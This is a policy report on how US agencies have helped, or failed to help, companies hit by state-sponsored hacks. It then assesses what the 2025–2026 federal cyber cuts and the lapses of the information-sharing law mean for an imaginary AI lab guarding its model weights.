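### Google and the NSA, 2010

In mid-December 2009, Google's own engineers discovered that hackers had broken into the company's systems. Google's *A new approach to China* (2010) reported that the hackers were in China and had stolen intellectual property, and that the company's investigators had found similar attacks on at least twenty other large companies. Google told those companies and the US authorities.

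The thieves reached the code for the system that let users sign in to many Google services at once. *Google's secret NSA alliance* (Harris, 2014) cites a former senior intelligence official who said Google traced the stolen data to a server in Taiwan, broke into the server and shared what it found. Of the six cases, this is the closest to a theft of model weights, because the thieves took valuable files that Google couldn't get back.

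Google then approached the NSA. In *Google to enlist NSA to help it ward off cyberattacks*, Nakashima (2010) cited unnamed sources who said the agency would look for weaknesses in Google's hardware and software, explain the intruders' methods and judge how sophisticated they were. The sources said the NSA would not see users' searches or emails, and Google would not share proprietary data. The two sides took weeks to negotiate the arrangement.

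Harris later gave a fuller account of the agreement, and Techdirt's *New Book Reveals Significant Cybersecurity Information Sharing Between Tech Companies And NSA* quotes it at length. Officials told him that Google agreed to provide information about the traffic on its networks in exchange for intelligence about foreign hackers. The two accounts are compatible if the traffic information consisted of addresses and volumes, but the agreement is still secret. An appeals court has let the NSA refuse to say whether it has any records of dealing with Google (Brown, 2012). So it's unclear what the NSA contributed, or whether its help stopped a later attack.

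Google was much less welcoming to the FBI. During the clean-up, its technicians found that the hackers had also entered a database of court orders for surveillance of Google users, some of them suspected foreign spies. Google alerted the FBI. *Chinese hackers who breached Google gained access to sensitive data* (Nakashima, 2013) reports that a supervisory agent then travelled to Google's headquarters to investigate, but that the company turned the agent away because it had no guarantees about the scope of the investigation. Google and the government argued for months over access to the technical logs.

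The FBI eventually found no damage to national security, so refusing the agent seems to have done little harm. But nobody could have known that at the time, and Chinese spies might have learned from the database that the FBI was watching them. The episode shows that a company can accept one agency's help while keeping another out, at least if it is as large as Google and can do its own repairs.

The length of the intrusion is also disputed. Most accounts put the start of the campaign in mid-2009, but former officials told Nakashima that the hackers had been inside Google for at least a year.

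### SolarWinds, 2020

In late 2020, FireEye, a security company that other companies hired after break-ins, discovered that it had been hacked too. Its staff noticed that someone had registered a second phone to an employee's login, and they traced the break-in to Orion, a SolarWinds program that organisations use to manage their networks. Russia's foreign intelligence service had hidden a backdoor in an Orion update that about 18,000 customers installed. The hackers went further into the networks of about 100 companies and nine federal agencies.

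The government had come close to finding the backdoor six months earlier. Wired reported in 2023 that in May 2020 the Justice Department noticed odd traffic from a server running Orion and called in Mandiant, then part of FireEye, but nobody found the cause.

After FireEye went public, the FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence set up a joint response with support from the NSA. Companies gave the agencies a great deal of information, which several officials said let them establish the scope of the campaign quickly (SC Media, *Statutory restrictions hindered federal response to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange*). The agencies collected evidence from many victims, and in April 2021 the White House publicly named the Russian service. This helped victims, because a company that knows it is dealing with a patient spy service has good reason to pay for a much longer search.

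FireEye, Microsoft and the registrar GoDaddy had already taken over an internet domain that the backdoor contacted, and used it to switch the backdoor off on many networks. This didn't remove the hackers from networks where they had installed other tools.

CISA ordered federal agencies to disconnect Orion, but it could only advise companies to do so. Even with binding orders and CISA's direct help, several agencies needed more than six months to remove the intruder. CISA was still helping them in June 2021, according to a GAO passage that House Oversight Committee Democrats (2022) quoted. A lab with a strong security team might be faster, but it shouldn't assume that federal responders could clear its network in a week.

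FireEye cooperated with the FBI's investigation, but little is public about what access the company gave the bureau. There is also no complete account of what the hackers took from all the victims.

### Microsoft Exchange, 2021: a warrant instead of consent

Many organisations use Microsoft Exchange for email and can run it on their own servers. In January 2021, a Taiwanese security firm told Microsoft about a serious flaw in the software, and the American firm Volexity noticed hackers exploiting Exchange servers. Microsoft released fixes on 2 March and blamed a Chinese state group for the attacks. Other hackers also attacked Exchange servers, and together they broke into tens of thousands of American organisations.

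The hackers often left a web shell on the server, a small file that lets anyone who knows its address and password run commands on the machine from a web browser. Microsoft's patch closed the original hole but didn't remove web shells already installed.

The agencies published instructions, and Microsoft released a one-click tool to simplify patching and clean-up. Packet Storm's *White House*, a news report on the lessons officials drew, cites the tool as an example of what companies can contribute to a national response. Despite the instructions and the tool, hundreds of owners still had web shells on their servers in April.

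The FBI then obtained a warrant from a federal judge in Texas. It copied one hacking group's remaining web shells as evidence and sent a command through each one that made the server delete it. The FBI announced the operation on 13 April and began notifying the servers' owners. It emailed those whose contact details were public and asked internet providers to notify others. Many owners therefore learned only afterwards that the FBI had accessed their servers.

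A court gave the FBI the right to enter. The owners hadn't asked for help and had no chance to refuse it, so this was not voluntary assistance. The case is no evidence of how an agency behaves when its access depends on a company's consent.

It also involved the deepest technical access of the six cases. Someone who can run commands on a server can often read the other files on it. If Larkfield, the imaginary lab, had kept its weights on one of those machines, the FBI would briefly have had something close to custody of them. The warrant limited the FBI to the web shells, but no technical control enforced that limit.

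Defenders of the operation can point out that the owners had had six weeks to act, and that criminals could have used the same web shells to install ransomware. But the FBI ran commands on the computers of people it didn't suspect of any crime, and a mistake could have broken their email, though no such damage became public. The operation also had limited benefit. The FBI didn't install Microsoft's patch or look for other malware, so owners who ignored its email could be hacked again.

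A lab with a competent security team would presumably have deleted the web shell in early March, so it has little reason to fear this kind of operation. But if a judge authorizes it, an agency can access a lab's servers even when the lab has declined its help.

### Email in Microsoft's cloud, 2023

In June 2023, security staff at the State Department noticed that someone was reading employees' email in Microsoft's cloud. The staff had written their own alert that searched a log of opened messages, which Microsoft supplied only with its more expensive subscriptions. The department told Microsoft, which had not detected the intrusion.

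The hackers, a Chinese group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, had a stolen signing key, which a cloud service uses to sign the digital passes that show a user has logged in. With it, the group could make valid passes for other people's accounts. It got into the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the Commerce Secretary, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

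The State Department detected an intrusion that Microsoft had missed, but nothing public suggests that the department used secret intelligence. It had paid for a detailed log, and someone on its staff had thought about what an intruder's activity would look like there. A private customer could have done the same. Microsoft later made the log available to more customers at no extra cost.

Only Microsoft could shut the hackers out, by withdrawing the key and blocking the forged passes. The government got access to Microsoft only later, through interviews and documents. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts, could not compel the company to testify, but Microsoft cooperated. In 2024 the Board concluded that the intrusion had been preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It remains unknown how the hackers got the key. Microsoft published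 a theory in 2023, then acknowledged that it had found no direct evidence for it.

Larkfield should worry about its own keys for the same reason. A key fits into a single short message, so its theft is much harder to notice than a transfer of the weights. A thief with the right key still needs to copy the weights, but might be able to do so while logged in as an engineer with permission to copy them.

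### Volt Typhoon, 2021 to 2026

According to *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026), Volt Typhoon is a Chinese state group that has been breaking into the networks of infrastructure companies in Guam and the mainland United States since mid-2021. Microsoft and the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) published their findings on the same day, 24 May 2023, so it is hard to tell who noticed the campaign first.

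In at least one case, the FBI clearly knew about an intrusion before the victim did. In November 2023, it phoned a manager at a power and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, to tell him that Chinese hackers had been in the utility's systems for nearly ten months. The security company Dragos then found that the hackers had moved around the network and copied data out, according to CybelAngel's *Volt Typhoon Is Still Inside US Infrastructure*. Of the six cases, this is the best example of an agency telling a victim something it didn't know, though a small-town utility is a much weaker defender than a leading AI lab.

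The agencies also issued public warnings. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, a joint advisory from 2024, describes the group's methods and includes a downloadable list of indicators. In January that year, Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, told Congress that the agency's teams had found and removed Chinese intrusions in several industries. She did not name the companies, so outsiders can't check how complete the removal was.

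The FBI also targeted the equipment the group used. Researchers at the telecom company Lumen (2023) had found the KV-botnet, a network of hijacked routers that relayed the group's traffic and hid its origin. In early 2024 the FBI and the Justice Department announced that they had disrupted the botnet, again with a court's approval to delete malware from private devices.

Kapko's *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (2026) reported in October that the hackers adapted by relying more on a method they had used since late 2023, which Lumen's researchers call Silent Train. They hijack several devices, such as home routers, and link them into a chain that leads to the target. They discard each chain after a single entry and can build a new one in less than two minutes. Zetter's *Silent Train* (2026) adds that they often leave within hours or even minutes and erase their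 traces before the victim notices.

Lists of malicious addresses can't do much to stop hackers who never use the same chain twice. Their sessions last about four hours on average. At one gigabit per second, that is enough time to copy 1.8 terabytes, nearly twice the amount in Larkfield's imaginary theft.

Other groups can hide their traffic without building such chains themselves. Lumen's *The Infrastructure Quartermaster* describes a system that gives Chinese espionage operators preconfigured relays and lets them design their own routes to a target.

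Lumen has notified hundreds of Silent Train victims over three years, so a private company is doing much of the warning in this case. The victims include defence contractors, telecom providers, universities and government bodies. Energy Department facilities have also been affected, according to sources cited in *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

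The group's purpose is still in dispute. US officials have mostly described the intrusions as preparation for sabotage in a war over Taiwan. Michael Horka, who led Lumen's research, told Zetter he thinks the group is also spying, because it has copied documents about military operations. Zetter notes that officials called the group extremely sophisticated for years while publishing little evidence. Lumen's report supports their claim of sophistication, but the companies at risk had to wait until October 2026 for many of the details.

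### Salt Typhoon, 2024 to 2026

Another Chinese state group, Salt Typhoon, broke into at least nine large telecom and broadband providers, including AT&T, Verizon and Lumen. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that the group targeted the phones of leading politicians, including Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate. *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (SC Media, 2026) reports that hundreds of companies were compromised, including Viasat, Charter and Windstream.

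Four companies on the list of victims had worked closely with the government on security. AT&T, Verizon and CenturyLink (now Lumen) received the NSA's secret signatures in the 2011 pilot, and Viasat was the last company to sell CISA's classified feed.

A company can evidently hold secret intelligence about foreign hackers, have years of contact with the agencies, and be badly hacked anyway. The classified data may still have been useful. The 2011 pilot protected defence contractors' traffic, whereas Salt Typhoon attacked the telecom companies' own equipment. CISA had also stopped supplying new classified indicators before the campaign became public.

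It's not clear who noticed the hackers first. Easterly said in January 2025 that CISA's staff had detected them on federal networks before anyone connected them with the telecom intrusions. She said this detection and tips from companies helped investigators find servers the group had rented.

T-Mobile found its own intruders after months of looking for suspicious activity. Its security chief, Jeff Simon, and three colleagues went to a data centre in Bellevue, Washington, and cut the cable of a compromised system. In TeleSemana's *T-Mobile revela cómo contuvo a Salt Typhoon* (2026), T-Mobile says the hackers came in through another provider's connection by impersonating a trusted router, and that it stopped them before they reached customers' calls or messages. It then described the technique to federal agencies and other telecom companies. TeleSemana points out that T-Mobile has not published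 enough detail for outsiders to verify the account.

Around the end of 2024, AT&T and Verizon also reported that they had dealt with the intruders. The Cyber Safety Review Board was investigating the case independently and might have tested these claims, but the government dismissed its members in January 2025. Intrusion attempts have continued, and T-Mobile counted 37 per cent more in a recent twelve-month period than in the year before, though it did not attribute the increase to Salt Typhoon.

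In June 2022, a report on telecom security commissioned by CISA described "major structural vulnerabilities" in US networks. CISA kept it from the public for four years. Senator Ron Wyden argues that if CISA had published the report in 2022, Congress could have imposed security standards on phone companies in time to prevent the hacks.

Wyden is probably right that secrecy weakened the pressure on the companies, but it is much harder to show that openness would have prevented the hacks. Two former officials told Gallagher that the hackers did not get in through SS7, an old protocol that telephone networks use to exchange calls and one of the weaknesses the report described. One of them said the group used it only for some early reconnaissance. General security standards might still have helped, because US and allied agencies reported in 2025 that the group mostly exploited known flaws in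 network equipment, which companies could have fixed. But Congress would have had to pass those standards, and the companies would have had to comply, all within about two years.

Compulsory measures have also had problems. US authorities had spent years pushing Chinese state-owned telecom companies out of American networks. In August 2026, a House investigation found that three of them still had equipment, data centre space and network connections in the country (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds*). One network appeared in the routes to servers that Salt Typhoon used. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese carriers never left US networks, House report says*, describes the report as bipartisan and says it links the companies' continued presence to the hack. But a network on the route to a hacker's server may only be passing traffic along, so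 the finding doesn't prove that the Chinese companies took part.

### Who finds intruders, and who gets them out

The table uses the Littleton utility and T-Mobile for the last two campaigns, since conditions varied so much between victims.

| Case | Who noticed first | How long the hackers had | Who shut them out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Google | About six months to a year | Google |
| SolarWinds | FireEye | About nine months | Each victim |
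| Exchange | Private researchers | About two months before Microsoft's repair | Owners, with the FBI deleting some web shells |
| Microsoft's cloud | State Department | At least a month | Microsoft |
| Volt Typhoon at Littleton | FBI | Nearly ten months | The utility, with outside help |
| Salt Typhoon at T-Mobile | T-Mobile | Not public | T-Mobile |

Private firms usually noticed the intrusions first, partly because they run the networks and can see what normal activity looks like. The NSA watches foreign networks and faces tight legal limits on watching domestic ones. State hackers exploit this by attacking from devices inside the United States, including some of those in the Silent Train chains.

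The firms that detected intrusions themselves had excellent security staff, and the Littleton utility did not. A leading AI lab is more like Google than Littleton, so it should expect to find many intrusions before an agency does. It would still want agency warnings, because Microsoft, also a strong defender, missed the theft of its own key.

Agencies helped most when they knew about several victims or about the attacker. FireEye could see what the hackers had done to it and its customers, but agencies could combine evidence from companies, federal networks and foreign intelligence. An agency can also get executives to act on something their engineers already know. Harris describes a 2010 NSA briefing about a flaw that could let hackers permanently disable personal computers. The manufacturers' chief executives already knew about the flaw, but they ordered their staff to fix it only after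 the briefing.

Removing an intruder requires detailed knowledge of the network, which outsiders seldom have. T-Mobile's staff could cut a cable because they knew what it was connected to. An FBI agent without that knowledge might have cut off a city's phone calls or missed a second connection. Agencies can tell a company's engineers where to look, but the engineers have to do most of the removal themselves.

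The third column of the table is the most worrying for an AI lab, because in every case with public dates, at least some victims were open to the hackers for a month or more. A thief who spread the copying of Larkfield's terabyte over 30 days would have finished in that time. Removing the hackers still helps a telecom company a great deal, because it ends the spying on future calls, but at Larkfield it would protect only the next model.

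In these cases, no agency is known to have used voluntary help to take a company's most valuable files. Google's refusal to admit the FBI agent suggests that a determined company can refuse an agency access. But the Google agreement is secret, and little is public about what investigators saw at other victims, so the lack of known abuse is only modest evidence that none occurred.

### Secret successes and public failures

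Suppose the FBI warns Larkfield that a foreign service has an engineer's password, and Larkfield changes it the same day. Neither would have much reason to announce this. The FBI would risk exposing its source, and Larkfield would be telling customers that spies had nearly got in. If the warning comes too late and the service steals the model weights, many more people will find out, and one of them may eventually talk to a journalist.

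This kind of secrecy can badly distort the record. Suppose agencies warn 100 companies and the warnings prevent a theft at 80 of them. If 2 of the 80 successes and 10 of the 20 failures become public, the help will seem to have worked in only 17 per cent of cases, when it actually worked in 80 per cent.

The public record can also make agencies look more effective than they are. Agencies choose to publicise some successes, such as CISA's anonymous examples of what its sensors found, but have little reason to reveal that they knew about an intrusion and failed to warn the victim. So the six cases can show what kinds of help are possible, but not how often help works.

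These cases also don't show what would have happened without the agencies' help. Google might have repaired its network just as well without the NSA. Littleton is stronger evidence that help mattered, because the utility had missed the hackers for almost ten months, but it might have found them soon afterward on its own.

Organizations that warn victims may already have better evidence in their records. Lumen has notified hundreds of Silent Train victims, and the FBI regularly warns companies. They could record whether each victim already knew about the intrusion and how long it took to remove the hackers after the warning. Comparing victims who were warned early with similar victims who were warned late would give a rough estimate of how much a warning helps. The hackers may have taken the most from victims who were warned late, so the comparison would have to account for how long the hackers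 had already been inside.

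## How reliable federal help has been since the 2025 cuts and lapses

Since January 2025 the government has cut its civilian cyber agency by about a third, shut several of the channels through which officials worked with companies, and twice let the 2015 information-sharing law expire. This is weak evidence of what federal help is worth, because many things changed at once and few people measured the effects. But it shows how suddenly some kinds of help can disappear, which Larkfield, the imaginary lab, couldn't learn from the agencies' own descriptions of their services.

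### CISA's lost staff and missing director

CISA lost roughly a third of its workforce to buyouts and budget cuts between the start of 2025 and May 2026, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive put the departures at more than a thousand people, including many experts in areas such as AI security. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, reported that the administration had forced out nearly all of the agency's senior career officials. CISA's chief AI officer left in 2025, and the agency had not filled the post by May 2026.

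The White House then proposed cutting as much as $707 million and up to 766 posts, which Axios described as another quarter of the staff. (That would be a quarter of about 3,060, probably more people than CISA still had, so the proposal presumably counted vacant posts.)

CISA has since started hiring again. In May its acting director, Nick Andersen, told employees that the agency planned to take on more than 300 people. *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* (Sabin, 2026) reported that by late November about 400 candidates were going through hiring or clearance checks and Andersen planned at least 600 more hires. A thousand recruits would roughly match the number who left, but they wouldn't bring back their predecessors' contacts. An industry source told Axios that the cuts had made it harder for companies to know whom to share threat intelligence with. Nearly all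 the organisations in the GAO's 2023 survey valued such relationships, which are likely to end when the officials involved take buyouts.

The agency has had no Senate-confirmed director in Trump's second term. One candidate, Sean Plankey, withdrew in 2026, and senators from both parties opposed the next, Mike LoSapio, a security executive at the data company Palantir. The White House's cyber coordinator, Sean Cairncross, left in November. Jay Clayton, who is also director of national intelligence and head of the White House's AI task force, is filling in until the Senate confirms a successor. A former senior official told Sabin that constant turnover had left the country without a cyber leadership team. A White House spokeswoman replied that cybersecurity was a top national security priority for the president.

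If Larkfield negotiates a partnership under NSPM-11, it should assume that the official it deals with may be gone within a year. An oral assurance that investigators will never ask for a disk image containing weights may not bind the next official.

The administration justifies reining in CISA by accusing the agency of restricting free speech through its work against disinformation, according to Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*. The Biden administration denied this and said the work had already ended. A source familiar with Trump's thinking gave Axios a more personal reason, that the president associates the agency with Chris Krebs, the director who vouched for the security of the 2020 election.

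Neither reason explains why CISA should lose specialists in AI security. Some may have accepted the buyouts because people with their skills can easily find other work. The country may also have lost less than the headcount suggests, because some experts doubted CISA's effectiveness before the cuts. CISA's automated feed lost most of its participants between 2020 and 2022, and the agency closed its classified feed in 2023, when it still had its full staff.

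### Boards, meetings and contracts that ended

Some help ended without any vote in Congress. In January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board, saying it wanted to stop the misuse of resources. Larkfield would never have called the Board in an emergency, but the Board's report on the theft of Microsoft's signing key gave other companies an independent account of what had gone wrong. If a thief takes a lab's weights, the other labs would want a similar account.

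In March 2025 the department also ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council. Federal law generally requires groups that give officials collective advice to announce their meetings and open them to the public, but the council was exempt, so companies and agencies could discuss weaknesses in private. An official can still speak to Larkfield alone. But if the official invites five labs to recommend a common defence against weight theft, government lawyers may have to consider whether the meeting must be open to the public.

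CISA reduced its funding for the main threat-sharing group for state and local governments that spring and stopped it at the end of September. The group began charging its members. This affects a lab mostly indirectly, because its data centre may depend on a town utility as small as Littleton's.

The July 2025 lapse of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's contract for CyberSentry, CISA's sensor programme, is more worrying. The sensors kept collecting data, but the laboratory's analysts had to stop reading it. CISA described the programme as fully operational, which may have been true in the sense that its own analysts were still at work. A company with a sensor in its building would have had trouble telling how many people, if any, were studying the data, and a week without warnings would not have shown that nothing was wrong.

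In the same year, CISA nearly let the contract expire for the standard public catalogue of software flaws that security teams everywhere use to decide what to fix. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) calls the episode a "contracting fiasco". Supporters of the catalogue now want to use the annual defence bill to write CISA's role into law.

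### A law that keeps expiring

The 2015 information-sharing law, which protects companies from lawsuits when they share threat information, was originally set to expire after ten years. Congress has since renewed it for a few months at a time.

| Dates | Protection for new sharing | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Until September 30, 2025 | In force | The original ten years ran out |
| October 1 to November 12, 2025 | None | Congress revived the law in the bill that ended a government shutdown |
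| November 12, 2025 to January 30, 2026 | In force | The extension ran out |
| January 31 to February 3, 2026 | None | Congress revived the law in another funding bill |
| February 3 to September 30, 2026 | In force | Congress extended it in a stopgap funding bill before it ran out |
| October 1 to December 11, 2026 | In force | The next expiry date |

The federal cyber information-sharing law was out of force for about 45 of the 430 days between October 1, 2025 and December 5, 2026, or about a tenth of the time. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, reported the law's first revival, and *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported the latest extension.

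The February bill also renewed the law retroactively from September 30, 2025, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, an analysis from the law firm Wiley. ("CISA 2015" is the lawyers' name for the statute, and the agency has the same initials.) So if Larkfield sent the government an indicator on October 20, 2025, it probably ended up with protection. But its lawyers couldn't have known that day that Congress would do this, and they would have had to decide as if it wouldn't.

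A lapse also affects what a lab may do on its own network. The law shields defensive monitoring from wiretap and surveillance rules (Constantin, 2026, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*). If the law lapsed, Larkfield would have to justify its monitoring under those older rules, which is easier if employees and customers have already consented in writing.

Because Congress keeps renewing the law inside funding bills, its legal protections and the government's funding can expire on the same night. During a shutdown, agencies send many employees home. A lab attacked in October 2025 would have had weaker legal protection for reporting the attack and fewer officials to report it to.

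### Why Congress has not settled it

A long-term renewal of the cyber information-sharing law has support in both parties, and the Trump administration's own cyber officials have asked for a plain extension. Senator Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's Homeland Security Committee, has blocked a long-term renewal. *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that Paul said he would support a long extension if it included his amendment, which would bar the government from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. He is angry about CISA's past efforts to influence how platforms handled posts on COVID-19 and the 2020 election. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses him of confusing the law with the agency.

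The two issues are separate, and the amendment would not affect threat indicators. Paul can reply that a bill everyone else wants is his best chance to pass a limit on officials, which he thinks matters more than the bill. Such bargaining is ordinary in Congress, but here it hurts companies that share threat data and have no part in the dispute.

On November 1, 2026, 35 business groups asked Congress to extend the law for ten years. They argued that AI systems can now find and exploit software flaws at machine speed, so defenders have to share information faster, which requires legal certainty (Starks quotes their letter). A ten-year extension would help firms prepare to share, though a six-month one would protect an indicator sent during those six months just as well. If Larkfield has to sign agreements, connect a server and train analysts before it can share anything automatically, it has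 little reason to start in November when the protection may end in December.

Renewing the law unchanged for ten years could disadvantage AI labs by leaving the old definitions in place until 2035. Michael Daniel, who runs the Cyber Threat Alliance, a sharing group for security companies, told Roll Call that he would prefer a medium-term extension to give Congress time to add matters such as distillation attacks. He thinks the existing wording could already cover much of what AI companies need, but a lab's lawyers may not want to rely on that interpretation.

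The House passed a defence bill on July 22 that contains the ten-year extension. The Senate's version doesn't contain it and failed a procedural vote on July 14, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The standoff was still unresolved in late November. Congress often finishes the defence bill at the end of the year or early in the next, so even if the extension survives the negotiations, it could come after the information-sharing law expires on December 11. A third lapse is quite possible unless Congress passes another short extension first. A separate law on protecting federal agencies' own networks expires the same day, which should matter to any company whose data those agencies hold.

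In January, Paul may lose the power to keep a bill off the committee's agenda. Sabin reports that James Lankford, also a Republican, will probably be the committee's next ranking member, its most senior senator from the minority party. Paul would then no longer be chairman. That would make a long renewal more likely but not certain, because individual senators have other ways to delay a bill.

Compulsory reporting can't yet fill the gap either. CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for its rule under the 2022 incident-reporting law, and Bureaucracy Times notes that the rule has been under White House review since October 1, 2026.

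### What changed, and what people only predicted

*America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, quotes a legislative staffer who expected that letting the law expire would cut threat-information sharing by "maybe" 80 to 90 per cent. No public count seems to show whether sharing fell by anything like that much during either lapse.

A fall that large is possible, because CISA's automated feed depended so heavily on a single private platform in 2024 that one company's lawyers could have caused the drop. In that case, the figure would be almost no evidence about other companies. The feed also shrank more between 2020 and 2022, when the law was fully in force, so legal protection isn't the only thing that determines its volume.

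Law firms made vaguer predictions. An October 2025 legal update on Mondaq, a site that republishes lawyers' articles, warned that the lapse might discourage sharing. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) thought the lapse might severely limit CISA's sharing work but leave the agency's core powers intact.

The lapse also affected the advice lawyers gave clients. Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?* told companies to keep re-examining how they shared information even after the November revival, because the law's future was still uncertain. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal of CISA 2015* (2025) said the revival had cleared up doubts about taking part in industry sharing groups, so some companies evidently had them. If an engineer at Larkfield has to wait two days for the legal department before warning another lab about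 a server, the attacker may have abandoned it before the warning arrives. Nobody has published how often companies waited or for how long.

Daniel gives the best first-hand account of what happened to sharing. In the CNAS article he co-wrote in March, he predicted that without the law's protections sharing would "sharply decline" in volume, speed and breadth. In October he told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" without a long-term extension. The law had been in force for most of the time in between, so the two statements don't quite conflict, but they suggest that companies with established habits of sharing can keep sharing through a short lapse in the law.

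Daniel also suspected that the uncertainty had discouraged organisations from starting to share or sharing more. This matters more to AI labs than to his members, because many labs would be starting without any sharing arrangements, while security companies have exchanged indicators for years under contracts that stay in force even if Congress misses a deadline.

The one clear change Daniel reported was that CISA was sending fewer alerts. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, now adds details such as severity to only some entries in the catalogue of software flaws. Daniel blamed lower staffing and funding for both changes. Researchers could check the claim about alerts by counting those CISA published before and after the cuts, though a lower count wouldn't necessarily mean that CISA had dropped anything important.

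The two lapses are poor tests of how much sharing depends on the law. The first coincided with a government shutdown of the same length, so any drop in sharing might have been due to absent officials rather than the law's expiry. The second lasted only a weekend and a Monday. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025), published less than three months before the first expiry, found that the law had "positively contributed" to sharing. It didn't estimate how much sharing would stop without the law, so it doesn't provide a baseline.

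GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), released on November 20, draws on documents, interviews and a multi-day meeting of experts. Several experts named insufficient data sharing as a key problem for defenders who use AI, and better sharing of threat information is one of the report's 16 policy options. The GAO lists these as possible choices and isn't recommending that Congress choose that one. According to Bureaucracy Times, the experts also worried that unclear liability makes companies reluctant to share information about AI tools, but the report doesn't mention that the law was due to expire three weeks later.

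Two of the report's examples help show which kinds of assistance matter. In June 2026, attackers used AI agents to test malicious code against different security products and find versions those products would miss. A list of known file fingerprints is not much use against this method. In February, an attacker with little skill used commercial AI services to break into devices that had weak passwords and no second login step, weaknesses a company can fix without a government briefing.

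### CISA's absence from the AI task force

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies and critical infrastructure. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, noted that CISA was absent. Experts warned in Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) that without CISA the group could struggle to work with infrastructure companies. CISA had already been left out in the spring, when other agencies got early access to Anthropic's Mythos model.

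CISA still has some roles. A White House order on AI made CISA, the NSA and the Treasury jointly responsible for setting up classified testing of AI models, according to the Brennan Center. In June, CISA also ordered civilian federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws within as little as three days. Andersen maintains that the agency is ready to play a leading part, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

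The administration has in effect told critics that other parts of the government can do the work. The White House spokeswoman told Sabin about a "whole-of-government approach," and a senior official argued that Clayton's intelligence and AI jobs already overlap with cybersecurity.

Less reliable help from CISA would matter less to Larkfield than to a water utility. A utility needs someone to scan its systems and explain what to fix, which CISA does for free. Larkfield can pay for those services, and the secret intelligence it can't buy comes mostly from the NSA and the FBI.

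Still, the other agencies can't fully replace CISA. A lab that sends its reports straight to the NSA can't count on the 2015 law's full protection. If CISA is too weak to help, labs that want assistance have to turn to intelligence or law enforcement agencies, and some will reasonably be more careful about what they share with those agencies.

### Preparing for help to disappear

Larkfield can sort the help it might accept by how it would end.

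| Help | What could end it | How soon Larkfield would notice | What it could use instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal protection for sharing | Congress misses a deadline | At once | Contracts with other labs, and a legal decision made in advance |
| Government analysts reading a sensor's data | A contract or its funding runs out | Perhaps never | Its own copy of the data and people to read it |
| Private meetings with officials and other labs | A department withdraws the legal exemption | At once | Meetings among the labs, without officials |
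| Incident responders | A shutdown or a shortage of staff | When it calls for help | A private firm that it already pays to be on call |
| Published alerts | Staff cuts | After months | Commercial research and other labs |
| A secret warning about a particular attack | The agency loses staff or its access to the attacker | Probably never | Nothing that it could buy |

A failure in federal help is more dangerous when Larkfield doesn't notice it right away. Its lawyers will quickly learn if the law lapses, but if nobody is reading its sensor data, Larkfield may go on trusting the sensor for months. It can test for this by arranging with the agency to run harmless simulated attacks at random times and checking whether anyone calls. If three in a row get no response, Larkfield should act as though it had no sensor.

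Under the illustrative formula from the measurement studies, Larkfield stops 77.3 per cent of intrusions when it has its own detection rate of 60 per cent and specific warnings from an agency. If staff shortages halve the chance that a warning arrives in time, it stops 68.6 per cent, and with no warnings it stops 60 per cent. If Larkfield had relied on the agency and spent less on its own security team, its own rate might have fallen to 50 per cent. It would then have stopped 71.6 per cent of intrusions while the help lasted, fewer than with the stronger team, and 50 per cent once the help ended.

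So Larkfield has to be able to detect an intruder, preserve the evidence and shut the intruder out by itself, at any hour and during a government shutdown. It also needs limits on outgoing data that work without any warning of a threat. It can't reproduce the NSA's view of a foreign hacking group, and there is very little evidence from 2025 and 2026 on whether that view has got better or worse, because nearly all the evidence concerns CISA.

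## What is on record about government help to AI labs

The NSA has intelligence that a lab can't buy, and it has had an office for AI security since 2023. There appears to be no public account of that office, or any other agency, stopping a theft of model weights from an AI lab. But officials and companies have announced a good deal of help, and some of it has started.

The table sorts these measures by how far along each one is. A measure is *announced* if someone has promised it, *begun* if someone has delivered part of it, and *shown to work* if there is evidence that it prevented a theft of weights or made one harder.

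| Measure | Stage | What it could do for model weights |
|---|---|---|
| The NSA's AI centre (2023) | Begun | Offer general advice, and perhaps secret warnings |
| An information-sharing centre for AI companies (July 2025) | Announced | Pass on news of attacks on other labs |
| Sharing among labs about distillation (April 2026) | Begun | Little, unless the labs widen it |
| Partnerships under NSPM-11 (June 2026) | Announced | Protect them directly |
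| A clearinghouse for software flaws (July 2026) | Begun | Close some of the holes that intruders use |
| A federal advisory on distillation (September 2026) | Begun | Very little |
| A White House accord with AI companies (September 2026) | Begun | Depends on what the auditors examine |

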